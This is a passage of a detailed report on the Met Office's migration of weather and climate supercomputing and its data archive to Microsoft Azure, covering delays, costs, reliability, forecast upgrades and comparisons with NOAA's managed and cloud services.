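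A settlement of this size doesn't prove that the Met Office broke the rules. If Atos had expected to make a 10% profit on a £1 billion contract, it could have sought about £100 million in damages. A government that thought it had a one in four chance of losing might sensibly pay £24 million to settle, even before counting legal costs. But although the Met Office had written in its 2020/21 accounts that it had "a strong case to defend", the size of the payment suggests that Atos's claim had some chance of success.

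Angela Rayner, then deputy leader of the Labour opposition, accused the Conservatives of using taxpayers' money to pay for their own mistakes. The Met Office told ITPro that the settlement was in taxpayers' best interest and that an independent review had found "no failures associated with governance or lack of controls". It added that it would apply any lessons from the review.

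## How was the move made, and what was finished by November 2026?

When the government settled with Atos in June 2022, the new supercomputer was due to start running the following month. The forecasts didn't move to it until almost three years later, and the new archive didn't open to outside researchers until August 2026.

### A start date that kept moving

The programme began in January 2018. According to BEIS, its investment committee approved the full business case on 11 February 2021 and the Treasury approved it on 3 March. BEIS also says the contract was signed in March, but the award notice dates the signing to 9 April, when BEIS says the implementation stage began. The Met Office wanted the service from 2022 because its Crays were due to reach the end of their lives late that year. Sheppard's *Microsoft brings Azure supercomputing to UK Met Office* gives the target as July 2022. That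 left Microsoft 15 months from April 2021 to install the machines, and the Met Office only a few months to move before the old ones were due to be retired.

| When the date was set | Expected start of Generation 1 |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | 2022 |
| 2021 | July 2022 |
| September 2022 | Financial year 2023/24 |
| 2024/25 | March 2025, for operational forecasting |
| Actual start | Spring 2025 |

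In 2022 BEIS blamed the delay on the chip shortage, which it called "a global market failure". By March 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had taken over the programme, and in its data on major projects it reported "substantial supplier delays" due to "supply chain issues and supplier performance". It didn't say what was wrong with Microsoft's performance, but it evidently thought the chip shortage was only part of the explanation.

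The same data gives some idea of what the delay cost. The programme had a budget of £101 million for 2023/24 and expected to spend £48 million, because Microsoft's missed milestones pushed payments into later years. The Met Office was therefore not paying in full for work it hadn't received, and the expected lifetime cost stayed at £1,242 million. The benefits did suffer. DSIT cut its estimate from £17.9 billion to £16.8 billion, mainly because of the delay. If the benefits were spread evenly over ten years, that would be about seven months' worth. (It is unclear whether these totals are discounted, so they can't be compared directly with the ones in BEIS's business case.)

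The programme's end date hardly changed. DSIT expected it to finish in July 2032, ten years after Microsoft's original start date. Unless the Met Office extends the contract, its forecasts will run on Azure for just over seven years in total.

### How officials rated the programme

The Infrastructure and Projects Authority (IPA) was the government's watchdog for major projects. Official ratings use three colours. Green means success looks likely, Amber means there are significant problems but they look manageable, and Red means success looks unachievable without major changes.

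The supercomputer programme's senior responsible owner, the official accountable for delivering it, rated the programme Amber in March 2023 and again in March 2024. The 2024 data include no rating from the IPA. However, the IPA reviewed whether the programme was ready for service in February 2024, though BEIS had planned that review for autumn 2023. The IPA gave a Green rating and made four recommendations.

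The Green rating for readiness is surprising, because Met Office scientists didn't start using the machine until about December 2024. The reviewers may have been judging the Met Office's preparations more than Microsoft's hardware. The Amber rating matched later events more closely.

In its annual report of July 2025, after the forecasts had moved, the Met Office still listed the supercomputer among its red risks, the most serious category. It said it had successfully managed the risks of the first installation, but was still concerned that later upgrades could be delayed or run into problems, and that rising costs could reduce the benefits.

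### Keeping the old machines alive

The Crays had to run for more than two years past their planned retirement. The Met Office's energy bill, the clearest sign of what this cost, rose from £8.0 million in 2021/22 to £13.4 million in 2024/25. Higher prices explain the rise, since electricity use fell by 3% over the same period.

Those figures cover the Exeter headquarters and the Met Office's frontline sites. The Crays used roughly 47 of the 56 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024/25, so their share of that year's bill was about £11 million. From the start of 2023 to the switch in spring 2025, their electricity probably cost about £24 million. The net cost of the delay would also have to account for the Met Office paying Microsoft less in the meantime, and for maintenance and spare parts, which tend to become more expensive as machines age.

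The equipment around the Crays was also wearing out. According to the annual report, cooling units near the end of their lives had failed unexpectedly and leaked refrigerant. The Met Office installed two new chillers, even though the Exeter site was about to lose the Crays, its largest source of heat. The chillers may still be useful because Exeter has other computers to cool.

### Moving a service that cannot stop

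Scientists began testing the Azure system around December 2024. By the time the Met Office reported on that financial year, its staff were running more than 200,000 jobs a day on it. The weather model was running routinely, but staff were still adapting the climate model to the new machine.

The old and new systems ran side by side for more than a month before the switch, according to the Met Office. In a parallel run, both systems take in the same observations and produce the same forecasts on the same timetable, but customers receive only the old system's output. Thirty days would cover at least 120 runs of the global model and 720 of the UK model, enough to show whether the new machine could consistently meet its deadlines.

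Comparing the results takes more than checking that they match, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation affects the answer. In the standard arithmetic used for scientific work, adding 1 to 10 quadrillion and then subtracting 10 quadrillion gives 0, because the computer can't store the extra 1 in so large a number. Subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1. Two machines that divide a forecast differently among their processors will add numbers in different orders, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, the tiny differences grow over the following days.

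Engineers therefore need to check that the differences are no larger than rounding would produce, and that both machines are equally accurate against the actual weather over many forecasts. The Met Office hasn't published its results or the standard the new system had to meet. Endersby's informal standard for success at this stage was that "nobody can tell the difference".

A 30-day trial is long enough to catch common faults but may miss rare ones. A fault that occurs at random about once every three months has less than a 30% chance of appearing in that time. A spring trial also can't show how the system copes with a winter of severe storms. However, the weather model was not new, so the trial mostly had to show that a different machine could run it properly.

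About two dozen people watched the switch in a large hall. Someone tapped a keyboard, the old system stopped processing observations, and the new one took over.

To be able to reverse a move like this, an organisation has to keep the old machine powered and maintained and make customers' data feeds easy to redirect. Reversing is harder for a weather service because each forecast uses the previous one as its background. If the Crays had been idle for a week, operators couldn't have resumed from where they stopped. They would have needed a recent starting state from Azure or several days of running to build up a good one. It isn't public how long the Met Office kept the Crays ready after the switch.

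### When did the switch happen?

The exact day of the switch is hard to establish. Horton (2025) gave the first public account on 20 May 2025, reporting in *New supercomputer means more accurate forecasts for Met Office* that the Met Office had "flipped the switch". But the Computer Weekly article marking the first anniversary appeared around 11 March 2026, which suggests the switch happened in March 2025. The Met Office had aimed to move its operational work by the end of that month.

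The annual report suggests a later date. Its environment section, which covers the year to 31 March 2025, describes the transfer of live forecasts as still to come, "as we move into the next financial year". The simplest reading is that the Met Office narrowly missed its target and moved the forecasts between 1 April and 20 May, although someone may have drafted the section before a switch in late March. The anniversary coverage may have counted from an earlier milestone, or the press event may have been early. May 2025 is the safest date to use, though it is the date of the announcement.

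### Why new science had to wait

The Met Office kept its forecasting models largely unchanged when it moved to the new supercomputer. It says it put stability "above all else" in the first year. If it had introduced a new model at the same time and the forecasts had got worse, its scientists would have struggled to tell whether the model or the supercomputer had caused the problem.

Keeping the model unchanged also meant the Met Office could still fall back on the Crays. A bigger model might not have finished in time on them, even if it ran comfortably on Azure.

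The Met Office had expected its first major upgrade on the new system in autumn 2025, but introduced it in January 2026, about eight months after the switch. News coverage followed in February, including The Independent's *Met Office’s ‘new supercomputer’ could help avoid flight delays* (2026). The annual report had promised "enhanced modelling resolution" with that upgrade, but the grid spacing of the main forecast models stayed the same.

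The pause in new science had begun long before the switch. The upgrade was the first major one to the operational weather models in more than three years, according to the Met Office's *New scientific model upgrade is a major step forward*, so the previous one must have been in 2022 or earlier, around the time the Crays were due to be retired. Those machines were nearly full, and staff were busy preparing to leave them. The new computer's late delivery therefore probably delayed improvements to the forecasts, though the Met Office hasn't given this as the reason.

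### The archive took another year

Moving the archive was a separate, slower job. Copying more than 220 petabytes of old data over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 200 days without a break, and reading it all from tape could easily take longer.

In the Met Office's account of the 2025 switch, Endersby said its large stores of old data had already moved to the Azure cloud. In the annual report that July, she called this "the world's biggest electronic transfer of locally housed data to the cloud". But in September 2025 the Met Office still described the tape system as its "sole long-term archive".

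Copying old files is only part of replacing an archive. The Met Office also had to set the right access rules for thousands of datasets, make the old commands work with the new storage, and keep adding new data without losing any. The tapes remained the official record until all of this was ready.

For about a year, the forecasts ran on Azure while the archive was still in Exeter. The Met Office presumably had to send the output it wanted to keep back to Exeter, although the new arrangement was supposed to avoid such transfers.

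Two support contracts, both ending in mid-2026, show when the Met Office expected to stop using the tapes. The Met Office reports paying IBM £473,942 before VAT to support the archive's software from January to June 2026. Oracle received £509,034 to support the tape libraries and drives for seven months from December 2025, according to the Met Office's *MASS Oracle Support* (2025). The Oracle notice gives two end dates, 30 June and 30 July, but seven months from 1 December ends on 30 June. The Met Office signed both contracts on 7 October 2025. Having two archives therefore added about £150,000 for each month when both contracts ran, a small amount compared with the main contract.

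On 10 August 2026, NCAS told researchers that the Azure archive was operational and that they could reach it from Monsoon or JASMIN. This was about six weeks after the support contracts were due to end. The Met Office may have moved its own staff first, extended the contracts, or accepted a few weeks with less support, but there is no public evidence for any of these.

### What researchers had to change

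Researchers could keep using MOOSE, the archive's command-line tool, but many had to edit their programs. JASMIN's *New MOOSE and MASS system* describes the main changes.

| | Old archive | Azure archive |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Separate ones for different systems, with long names | One, such as "jane.smith" |
| Login | A settings file on the user's computer | A command, then a code typed into a web browser |
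| Access to data | Depended on which system the user was on | The same from every system |
| Checking copies | Adler-32 checksum | MD5 hash |
| Cost of stored data | Shown in some listings | Not shown |

The login could be awkward for programs that fetch data overnight, because nobody is there to type in a code. How awkward it is depends on how long each login lasts.

Access rights were a more serious problem. Some researchers used data from projects they didn't belong to, which the rules allowed. JASMIN warned that a few of them might temporarily lose access despite efforts to prevent this, and told them to contact the Monsoon helpdesk.

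The change in checksums can break old programs. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and two copies with the same code are almost certainly identical. Adler-32 and MD5 give different codes for the same file, so a program that compared a new code with one saved from the old archive would report that every file was damaged, even if none were.

Some commands have disappeared, including "defer" and "quality", along with options to compress files in transit and to set how many transfers run at once. Other commands behave differently. For example, "select", which extracts part of a dataset, now fails if two of the resulting files would have the same name. New features include searching for files by patterns in their names.

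### What "completes" can mean

By November 2026, forecasting had been running on Azure for about a year and a half, and the archive had been open to outside users for three months. The status of the rest of the programme is less clear.

| Part | State in November 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operational forecasting | Moved | The Met Office announced the switch in May 2025 |
| Research computing | Probably moved | Scientists had used Azure since about December 2024, but there is no confirmed date for the end of the climate model's move |
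| Archive | In use | NCAS announced it in August 2026 |
| Retirement of the Crays and tape libraries | Unconfirmed | The Met Office planned to decommission parts of its Exeter infrastructure |
| Generation 2 | Still to come | The Met Office expects it in 2027 |

Reasonable evidence suggests that research has moved too. In May 2025 Ségolène Berthou, who leads work on combined models of the ocean and atmosphere, said the system her team was preparing already ran faster and more smoothly on Azure. In 2026 the Met Office described its first year of running a national supercomputing system "entirely in the cloud", which, if literally true, includes climate research. The main doubt is over Monsoon, the service shared with outside researchers, which NCAS has described as hosted in Exeter.

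There is a plan for the old equipment, but no confirmation that anyone has carried it out. The Met Office expected its electricity use in Exeter to fall as it took machines out of service, so its energy figures for 2025/26 and 2026/27 would be a good way to check. If the Crays are off, most of the 56 gigawatt-hours should no longer appear in those figures.

"Completes" most plausibly means that the first generation of the service is now whole, with the computers and the archive both working in Azure. The archive was the last large piece to arrive, which would explain why the announcement came in November 2026 and not when the forecasts moved.

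The programme as a whole continues until 2032, according to DSIT, and includes expanding the network of weather instruments, improving the systems that process forecasts, and decommissioning. The Met Office called the completion "another major milestone" in the programme. Microsoft still has to replace the first generation of machines with the second, and the Met Office will have to move its forecasts again.

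## Has the service been reliable, and have forecasts improved?

In March 2026, around the first anniversary of the move to Azure, the Met Office gave journalists three reliability figures for the service. The highest was 100%, for critical workloads, presumably the jobs behind its routine forecasts and warnings. It is harder to tell whether forecasts have improved. The Met Office upgraded its models in January 2026 and says their scores went up, but it has published few numbers, and some of the new science was ready before the new machines were.

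### The first-year figures

| Part of the service | Availability | Time lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | 99.77% | About 20 hours |
| Integrated services | 99.95% | 4.4 hours |
| Critical workloads | 100% | None |

ITPro reported all three figures, and Computer Weekly reported those for the supercomputers and critical workloads. The figures come from the Met Office and its supplier, and no outside party has published a check of them.

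ITPro also reports that Charles Ewen said the 1.8 million cores operate at "three-nines uptime". Three nines means 99.9%, which allows 8.8 hours of lost time a year, but the supercomputers lost more than twice that. Ewen may have been speaking loosely or referring to the integrated services.

The 20 hours could be an average across the four supercomputers. It could also measure lost capacity, in which case about 4,100 of the 1.8 million cores were out of action on average, and forecasters would hardly have noticed. All four machines can't have been down together for that long, because the UK model runs every hour and critical work would have stopped. Operators often leave planned maintenance out of such figures, and it isn't clear whether the Met Office did.

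"Integrated services" probably means the supercomputers together with the storage and data processing around them. The availability figure for integrated services is higher than the one for the supercomputers, which would be impossible if every part had to work at once. Either the integrated services can switch from one supercomputer to another, or many of them don't need a supercomputer at all.

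Rounding could hide few failures in the 100% figure. If the Met Office rounded it to two decimal places like the others, critical work was down for less than half an hour in the year. If it counted forecast runs instead of time, a single failure among the UK model's 8,760 runs a year would have lowered that model's score to 99.99%. However, the "year" may have been slightly short, because the forecasts may not have moved to Azure until April or May 2025.

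### How critical work keeps going when machines fail

Critical work can reach 100% because it needs only a small part of the system. The main global forecast uses about 4% of one of the four supercomputers, so if that machine fails, operators can run the forecast on another and delay research jobs. ECMWF plans its own supercomputers in a similar way. Modigliani, Palkovič, Kitchen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services* that it keeps enough spare capacity for faults and urgent reruns. Researchers use what the forecasts don't need.

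The timetable also has some slack. On the old Crays, a 44-minute global run could have failed after 15 minutes, restarted from the beginning and still finished within its one-hour limit. A short fault between two runs may not delay any forecast.

Most of the lost time therefore falls on research, which can usually tolerate the delay. A climate run that takes 400 days would lose about 22 hours at 99.77% availability. It would also have to repeat any work done since it last saved its state, so modellers save long runs at regular intervals.

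Microsoft's Erin Chapple told reporters that automatic monitoring finds faults faster than was possible on the Met Office's own premises, and that long jobs continue with "minimal or zero impact". ITPro attributes almost the same words about monitoring to the Met Office's Ewen, so it is hard to tell whether the Met Office endorsed that claim or only Microsoft made it.

### What a second site adds

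Suppose each of the two data centres were down 0.23% of the time, and their failures had nothing to do with each other. The chance that both were down at a given moment would be 0.23% of 0.23%:

Time with both sites down = 0.0023 × 0.0023 × 525,600 minutes in a year = 2.8 minutes a year

This is a long-run average. If each site had four five-hour failures a year, failures at two sites would overlap about once in 50 years, for two or three hours, which a weather service could tolerate.

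The calculation fails if one fault can stop both sites. If 1% of each site's lost time came from such faults, both sites would be down together for another 12 minutes a year, four times as long as coincidence alone would cause. At 5%, it would be another hour.

The two sites share risks besides those from Azure's software, which engineers can limit by installing changes at one site first and waiting. Both need network connections to receive observations and send out forecasts. An operator who misreads a fault could give both sites the same wrong command. Both are also in southern England, where one storm or grid failure could affect them both, although data centres have backup generators for power cuts.

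The Met Office's own software is another weakness the sites share. If a corrupted batch of observations crashes the Unified Model at one site, it will probably crash the same version at the other, however well Microsoft runs the machines.

The first-year record suggests that shared faults were absent or too short to matter, but it can't show how common they will be over ten years. If such faults stopped both sites once every five years on average, there would still be an 82% chance of a first year without one.

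### Compared with the Crays

The Met Office says availability and reliability "matched or even exceeded" those of its previous systems, but it gives no figures for the old machines. The claim is plausible, but any improvement may be small. The Met Office ran its time-critical forecasts on a pair of identical Crays for the same reason it now uses several machines, so availability for critical work may already have been close to 100%. Its old operating records would show whether it was.

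The first year on Azure included a difficult winter. The Met Office reports in *How accurate was the Met Office during winter's weather?* that it issued or amended 230 severe weather warnings, including a red one for Storm Goretti in January. A storm makes a failure more harmful but hardly changes the supercomputers' work, because the models do roughly the same calculations in any weather. The extra load falls on the website and app, which had 4.2 million and 6.5 million sessions respectively on 8 January.

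### The January 2026 upgrade

The Met Office tests each new complete set of operational models, which it calls an "operational suite", as a "parallel suite" alongside the old one before introducing it. Suite 47 went into operation in January 2026, and the Met Office announced it in February. In *Met Office launches major upgrade to forecasting system*, Simon Vosper, the Met Office's science director, called the suite "the biggest positive step in our forecasting systems for many years".

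The largest changes to the UK models concern clouds. The new scheme, CASIM, tracks the number of cloud particles as well as their mass. The number matters because the same mass of water can form one raindrop 2 millimetres across, which falls within minutes, or a million droplets a hundredth as wide, which stay in the air as cloud or fog. A model that tracks only mass relies on an assumption about how the water is divided. According to the Met Office, the upgrade gives more realistic light rain along weather fronts.

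A separate cloud scheme estimates how much of each grid square is cloudy. This is difficult where damp air lies beneath a layer of warmer, dry air, because one square can contain both. The new version is "bimodal", which means it can treat the two kinds of air separately instead of averaging them. The Met Office says it reduces the models' tendency to produce too much low cloud. The Met Office has also resumed feeding visibility measurements into its models, after introducing new quality checks. These measurements help with forecasting fog, which can close airports.

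Forecasts of UK winter temperatures should improve because the models now drift less towards the cold as a forecast goes on. This kind of consistent error is costly for councils, which have to decide in the afternoon whether to grit their roads.

The aircraft data come from Mode-S, the system through which aircraft answer air traffic control radar. The replies include speed and heading, which forecasters can use to calculate the wind. For example, an aircraft moving through the air at 450 knots and over the ground at 500 knots in the same direction has a 50-knot tailwind. Forecasters can also calculate the temperature, because an aircraft's airspeed divided by its Mach number gives the speed of sound, which depends on the air's temperature. The replies provide more measurements at many heights, which improves the starting conditions for each forecast.

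The Met Office also recalibrated its ensemble. When a well-calibrated ensemble gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. If the forecasts in an ensemble are too alike, the ensemble is overconfident and can miss a storm. The UK ensemble now includes new random variations in the model's physics, and the global ensemble runs for ten days, up from seven.

The Met Office reports that its global model now produces fewer unrealistic spikes of rain and deeper, better-defined tropical cyclones. The upgrade also introduced the first operational parts of the software that will replace the current modelling system. These parts process incoming observations, and the Met Office can now test them in daily use before it replaces the forecast model itself.

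### How much of this needed a new supercomputer?

The science minister, Lord Vallance, said the new supercomputer "has allowed more accurate forecasting, particularly for cloud and fog". ITPro wrote that the new model would not have been possible without the partnership with Microsoft. The timing suggests that the computer contributed less than these claims imply. David Flack of the Met Office presented an evaluation of the UK physics package, RAL3, at a conference in July 2023 (Flack, Bush and colleagues, *Evaluation of the Met Office Unified Model/JULES third Regional Atmosphere and Land configuration*), but Met Office scientists didn't start using the Azure machines until about December 2024. *The third Met Office Unified Model–JULES Regional Atmosphere and Land Configuration, RAL3* (Bush, Flack and colleagues, 2025) later described the package in full.

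| Change | Did it need the new machines? |
|---|---|
| Aircraft and visibility data | Probably not, since they add little computing |
| Statistical correction of model output | Almost certainly not |
| New cloud physics | The science didn't, but running it every hour may have |
| Ten-day global ensemble | Probably not for its size alone |

A rough calculation suggests that even the longer ensemble, the change that seems most likely to have needed a bigger computer, could have run on the old Crays. Its three extra days take about 1.8 times as much computing as one main global forecast. At the speed of the 2018 global run (44 minutes on 18,000 cores), they would need about 24,000 core-hours, or 95,000 a day for four runs. The old Crays supplied 11 million core-hours a day, so the extension would have used about 1% of their capacity. Even if the ocean model doubled that, the Met Office could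 have made room by slightly reducing research computing.

There is less evidence on the cloud physics. Tracking the number of particles adds calculations in every cell, and the UK models have to meet a strict timetable, so the scheme might have been too slow for the operational Crays. The Met Office hasn't published run times for the new physics on either system.

Earlier upgrades improved forecasts without a new machine. According to the Met Office's *Parallel Suite 43 release notes*, one upgrade used an archive of the model's past errors to correct forecasts, which reduced systematic errors and gave the ensemble a more realistic spread. The upgrade also added data from satellite instruments the Met Office had not used before. Before moving to Azure, the Met Office also rebuilt the system that blends several models and ensembles into the forecasts on its website and app.

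The new supercomputer may have contributed to the upgrade mainly by ending the long pause in new science. RAL3 went into operation two and a half years after Flack's talk, so some of the improvement in 2026 comes from delayed work.

### What the scores show

The Met Office says the upgrade brought "a measurable improvement" in the scores of both its global and UK models, but neither its announcement nor its technical overview gives the measurements. Met Office scientist Beth Woodhams described the upgrade to US forecasters in an April seminar, *Recent model upgrades at the UK Met Office* (Woodhams, 2026). The seminar abstract also gives no scores, but it says the changes should be noticeable to forecast users and that the assessment drew on working meteorologists' opinions as well as statistics.

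The Met Office publishes accuracy figures for its finished forecasts, based on about 120 places around the UK. It counts a temperature forecast as accurate if it is within 2°C, a wind speed forecast if it is within five knots, and a wind direction forecast if it is within 22.5 degrees. The Met Office's *How accurate was the Met Office forecast during a record-laden spring?* gives the spring figures.

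| Forecast | Winter 2025/26, 1 day ahead | Spring 2026, 1 day ahead | Winter, 5 days ahead | Spring, 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum temperature | 96% | 95% | 74% | 77% |
| Minimum temperature | 83% | 86% | 58% | 59% |
| Wind speed | 89% | 90% | 76% | 81% |
| Wind direction | 73% | 89% | 49% | 63% |

Seven of the eight scores rose, and the new models were in use for only the last part of winter but all of spring. The upgrade may not explain the rise, because the weather changed as well. Winter was stormy, while much of spring was settled, and the Met Office issued or amended only 24 warnings. The score for wind direction one day ahead rose by 16 percentage points, far more than any other. A single upgrade is unlikely to have caused that, and a difference in the weather or the scoring is a better explanation.

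Will Lang, the chief meteorologist, said that forecasting usually gets harder towards summer, so steady accuracy in spring is mildly encouraging. Storm Dave was the most severe April windstorm since the Met Office began naming storms in 2015, and the Met Office issued its first wind warning for it more than three days ahead. But it often gave good warning of storms before the upgrade too.

A comparison with spring 2025 would remove the effect of the season, but the weather would still differ between the two years. The fairest test is to run the old and new models on the same days and score both, as a parallel suite allows. The Met Office must have these results, and publishing them would answer most of the question of whether forecasts have improved.

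Comparisons with other forecasters are no more favourable. ECMWF increased its lead over other global centres in medium-range forecasts of the upper air, according to its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. The evaluation covers a period before the Met Office's upgrade, when the Met Office's models had gone three years without major new science, so the 2026 evaluation will be a better test. ECMWF is also judging its own forecasts.

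### Are 14-day forecasts as good as seven-day ones were?

In May 2025 Ewen said the new computer would "in the near future" allow 14-day forecasts about as accurate as those then made for seven, eight or nine days. This aim is very ambitious because it means gaining at least five days of lead time at once, while the usual rule of thumb is that forecasters gain about one day per decade. By that rule, a five-day forecast now is about as good as a four-day forecast was ten years ago.

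By October 2026 the Met Office had opened a 14-day forecast to everyone who uses its app or website, according to its *Met Office app FAQs*. The first ten days have hourly detail. For days 11 to 14, users get a daily outlook for temperature, rain and wind, with a range of possible outcomes and a level of certainty.

Giving less detail for later days is a sensible way to present an uncertain forecast, but it also suggests that accuracy hasn't kept up with the forecast's length. The Met Office says detailed prediction is difficult beyond seven days and that weather symbols become less useful after ten. If day 14 were now as predictable as day seven was in 2025, the Met Office could give it the same hourly detail. The extra length doesn't depend on the new supercomputer, since the Met Office says it has been able to produce longer-range forecasts "for some time". None of its four main forecasting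 models runs beyond ten days, so the last four days must come from another source, such as its seasonal system or ECMWF's ensemble.

The published scores can't settle the matter because they stop at five days. They would also need a baseline. Suppose someone who always predicted the average temperature for the time of year would be within 2°C half the time. A forecast that was right 59% of the time would then be only slightly better than that guess. Forecasters measure this with a skill score, which can take the form:

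Skill = (accuracy − accuracy of the simple guess) ÷ (100% − accuracy of the simple guess)

If the baseline were 50%, the spring forecasts of maximum temperature five days ahead, which scored 77%, would have a skill of 54%. The forecasts of minimum temperature, which scored 59%, would have a skill of 18%. The real baseline varies by place and season, but the example shows how little skill some forecasts have left to lose after day five. To show it had met Ewen's aim, the Met Office would need to publish the skill of its forecasts for days seven to nine in 2025 and for day 14 now. On present evidence, its forecasts now extend to 14 days but almost certainly lack the accuracy Ewen aimed for.

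### Climate and ocean research

The clearest report from a researcher still dates from the launch, when Ségolène Berthou said her team's combined model of the ocean and atmosphere ran faster on Azure. In the Met Office's account of the switch, she said the extra speed would let the team simulate longer periods and have more confidence in its climate projections. Longer simulations help because they are more likely to include rare extremes. A once-in-50-years heatwave has a 33% chance of appearing in a 20-year run, but an 87% chance in a 100-year run.

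In an article that Microsoft wrote and the Met Office republished, Berthou gave no timings and described a system her team was still preparing. Vosper promised that finer grids, many more model runs and more complex science would follow.

Some ocean forecasts have since improved, according to the Met Office's overview of the January upgrade. The models of the seas around the UK now forecast seven days ahead and have a smaller temperature error below the surface of the North Sea. The seasonal forecasting system also predicts northern winters better, although the Met Office says there is "some statistical uncertainty" in that result. Scientists test seasonal forecasts by running them for past years, and each year has only one winter, so even 25 years of tests may not be enough to distinguish a real improvement from chance.

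A simple measure for climate research would be how many years a given model can simulate in a day. NCAS has published these figures for ARCHER2, the national research supercomputer, and running the same tests on Azure would show how much faster the Met Office's scientists can now work.

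## Is it the first of its kind in the world?

The Met Office's claim is true only if its service is the first to be cloud-based, fully managed by its supplier, used for weather and climate science, and in operational use. The closest rival is the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency that includes the US National Weather Service. NOAA had a fully managed supercomputer producing its forecasts years before the Met Office did, so the claim depends mostly on the word "cloud".

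### NOAA's earlier managed service

NOAA gradually stopped running its own supercomputers. In September 1999 an electrical fire broke out in its one large Cray. NOAA's backup, a pair of smaller machines, could run the models only at lower resolution, which disrupted service to customers. NOAA then switched to identical pairs of supercomputers, so that either machine could do the whole job. Later it put a pair in a building owned by IBM, which made the machines, and then split the pair between two sites 320 km apart. David Michaud, who runs central operations at the National Weather Service, told this history at an ECMWF workshop. According to Michaud (2025), in *Past, Present, and Future of HPC*, NOAA contracted for each of its last two generations of machines as a "complete managed service", with both data centres owned by the contractor. It replaced the older of those generations in 2022.

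NOAA's present pair of supercomputers, Dogwood in Virginia and Cactus in Arizona, are HPE Cray EX machines, the same type as the Met Office's. NOAA (2022), announcing that June that they were in use, said that General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), a US government contractor, is their "owner/operator" and supplies the staff, buildings and computing parts. When GDIT won the contract in February 2020, it described the deal as "supercomputing resources as-a-service" in *NOAA Awards General Dynamics High Performance Computing Contract*. The UK government announced its own plans the same month.

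Dogwood and Cactus have each had a peak speed of 14.5 petaflops since an expansion in 2023, according to *NOAA Migrates Weather Supercomputing System to Google Cloud* (Smith, 2026). That makes each about as fast as one of the Met Office's four machines. Together they have about 786,000 cores, less than half the Met Office's total.

The two contracts are alike in other ways. GDIT works for a fixed price and has to absorb any rise in its costs, including the pay of supercomputing specialists, according to Washington Technology's *Unique procurement approach triples weather forecasting power* (2022). But NOAA told the two bidders, GDIT and IBM, how much it would spend and asked for the best system they could build for the money, whereas the Met Office specified a sixfold increase in capacity and let bidders compete partly on price.

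NOAA also committed itself to less than the Met Office did. Its earlier contracts had required bidders to guarantee performance ten years ahead, but this time it asked them to propose only the first phase (NOAA, 2022). That left it free to choose a different kind of system for the next phase, which it has now done. The Met Office ordered both generations of its supercomputer from Microsoft at the start and relies on a market check to keep the second one competitive.

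A fully managed service should also hold the supplier to agreed results. Michaud lists NOAA's minimum requirements as 99.9% for operational use, 99% for on-time product delivery and 99% for system availability. The Met Office's supercomputers were available 99.77% of the time in their first year, which would comfortably meet NOAA's availability requirement. None of the three figures the Met Office gave measures how often forecasts arrived on time, which matters more to the people who use them.

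The US Air Force has a managed arrangement too, though its supplier is another part of government. *US Air Force, ORNL launch next-generation global weather forecasting system* (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2021) says that the laboratory, in Tennessee, bought two Cray EX machines and manages them mainly for the Air Force's forecasters. *For Air Force weather experts, the cloud is the future* (Albon, 2025) reports that the Air Force moved its supercomputing there from a base in Nebraska because Oak Ridge could better provide the power and cooling. The Air Force also hired Amazon for cloud services. Officials told Albon that they expected to finish moving to the cloud in 2026, even though the supercomputers were in a government laboratory. A weather organisation that says it has moved to the cloud may therefore mean only its data and websites, not the machines that run its models.

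### NOAA's move to Google Cloud

On 27 July 2026, NOAA announced that it would move its operational supercomputing to the commercial cloud, with Google as the main provider. NOAA plans to set up the computing first, then move its forecast models one by one. It expects to transfer operations, including its main global model and global ensemble, "through early 2027" and to complete the move by December 2027.

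NOAA's Dogwood and Cactus supercomputers are nearing the end of their planned use. Michaud said the agency wanted to balance computing capacity with flexibility when replacing them, according to FedScoop's *NWS transition to cloud supercomputing could help fuel AI weather prediction*. Traditional and AI models need very different amounts and kinds of computing, and a fixed machine is hard to adapt if the mix changes quickly. NOAA also wants to add computing at busy times such as the tropical storm season.

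Two NOAA projects have involved cloud computing, but neither counts as operational use. Developers designed NOAA's Warn-on-Forecast System to run in a cloud. The system is meant to give faster warnings of tornadoes, severe thunderstorms and flash floods, but it has stayed in demonstration mode, partly because NOAA had no operational cloud to run it in. In an earlier project, NOAA's scientists built a prototype of a new high-resolution model in the cloud because the agency's own supercomputers were too busy, according to Intel's *NOAA Builds a Weather-Ready Nation*.

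NOAA's new system will be closer to an ordinary cloud than the Met Office's is. Microsoft installed four Crays specially for the Met Office, whereas NOAA's models will run on Google's H4D virtual machines, which have AMD processors and a fast network, according to *Modernizing the skies* (Mitchell, 2026). A virtual machine is all or part of a physical computer that software presents to the customer as a separate one. Mitchell, a vice president at Google, calls this a move to "the public cloud". Google may still have to reserve machines for NOAA's routine forecasts, since they need thousands of cores at fixed times, but neither Google nor NOAA has given details.

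NOAA's move is also a bigger technical change. The Met Office moved from one type of Cray to a newer one, while NOAA has to adapt its models to a different kind of machine with a different network. If those models run on time on Google's virtual machines, that will be much better evidence for cloud forecasting than the Met Office's experience, because the Met Office still uses conventional supercomputers.

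NOAA has made some progress since July. Michaud told FedScoop that the agency was working with Google on a small early-access system and planned to run performance tests. He expected a full-size system by the start of 2027 and said he felt "very confident". However, *NOAA wants better forecasts* (Robles, 2026) reports that in late October the agency was still working out how to make the transition.

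That timetable looks tight. If the full-size system is ready only around New Year, NOAA will have little time to test it before moving any forecasts in early 2027, and most of the models will probably have to follow later in the year. The Met Office's scientists began testing their new machine about five months before the switch and didn't have to learn a new type of supercomputer. But Google may be able to use equipment it already has, whereas Microsoft had to wait for new Crays during a chip shortage.

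NOAA can fall back on its contract with GDIT, which runs for eight years, until about February 2028 if the term began with the award. NOAA can extend it by two more years. Neither NOAA nor Google mentioned GDIT when announcing the move, so it is unclear whether the company will help run the new system.

NOAA and Google both described NOAA as "one of the first" operational forecasting centres to make such a move, though they would have had good reason to say "the first" if they had believed it. By then the Met Office's forecasts had been running on Azure for more than a year.

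### Why ECMWF keeps its own supercomputers

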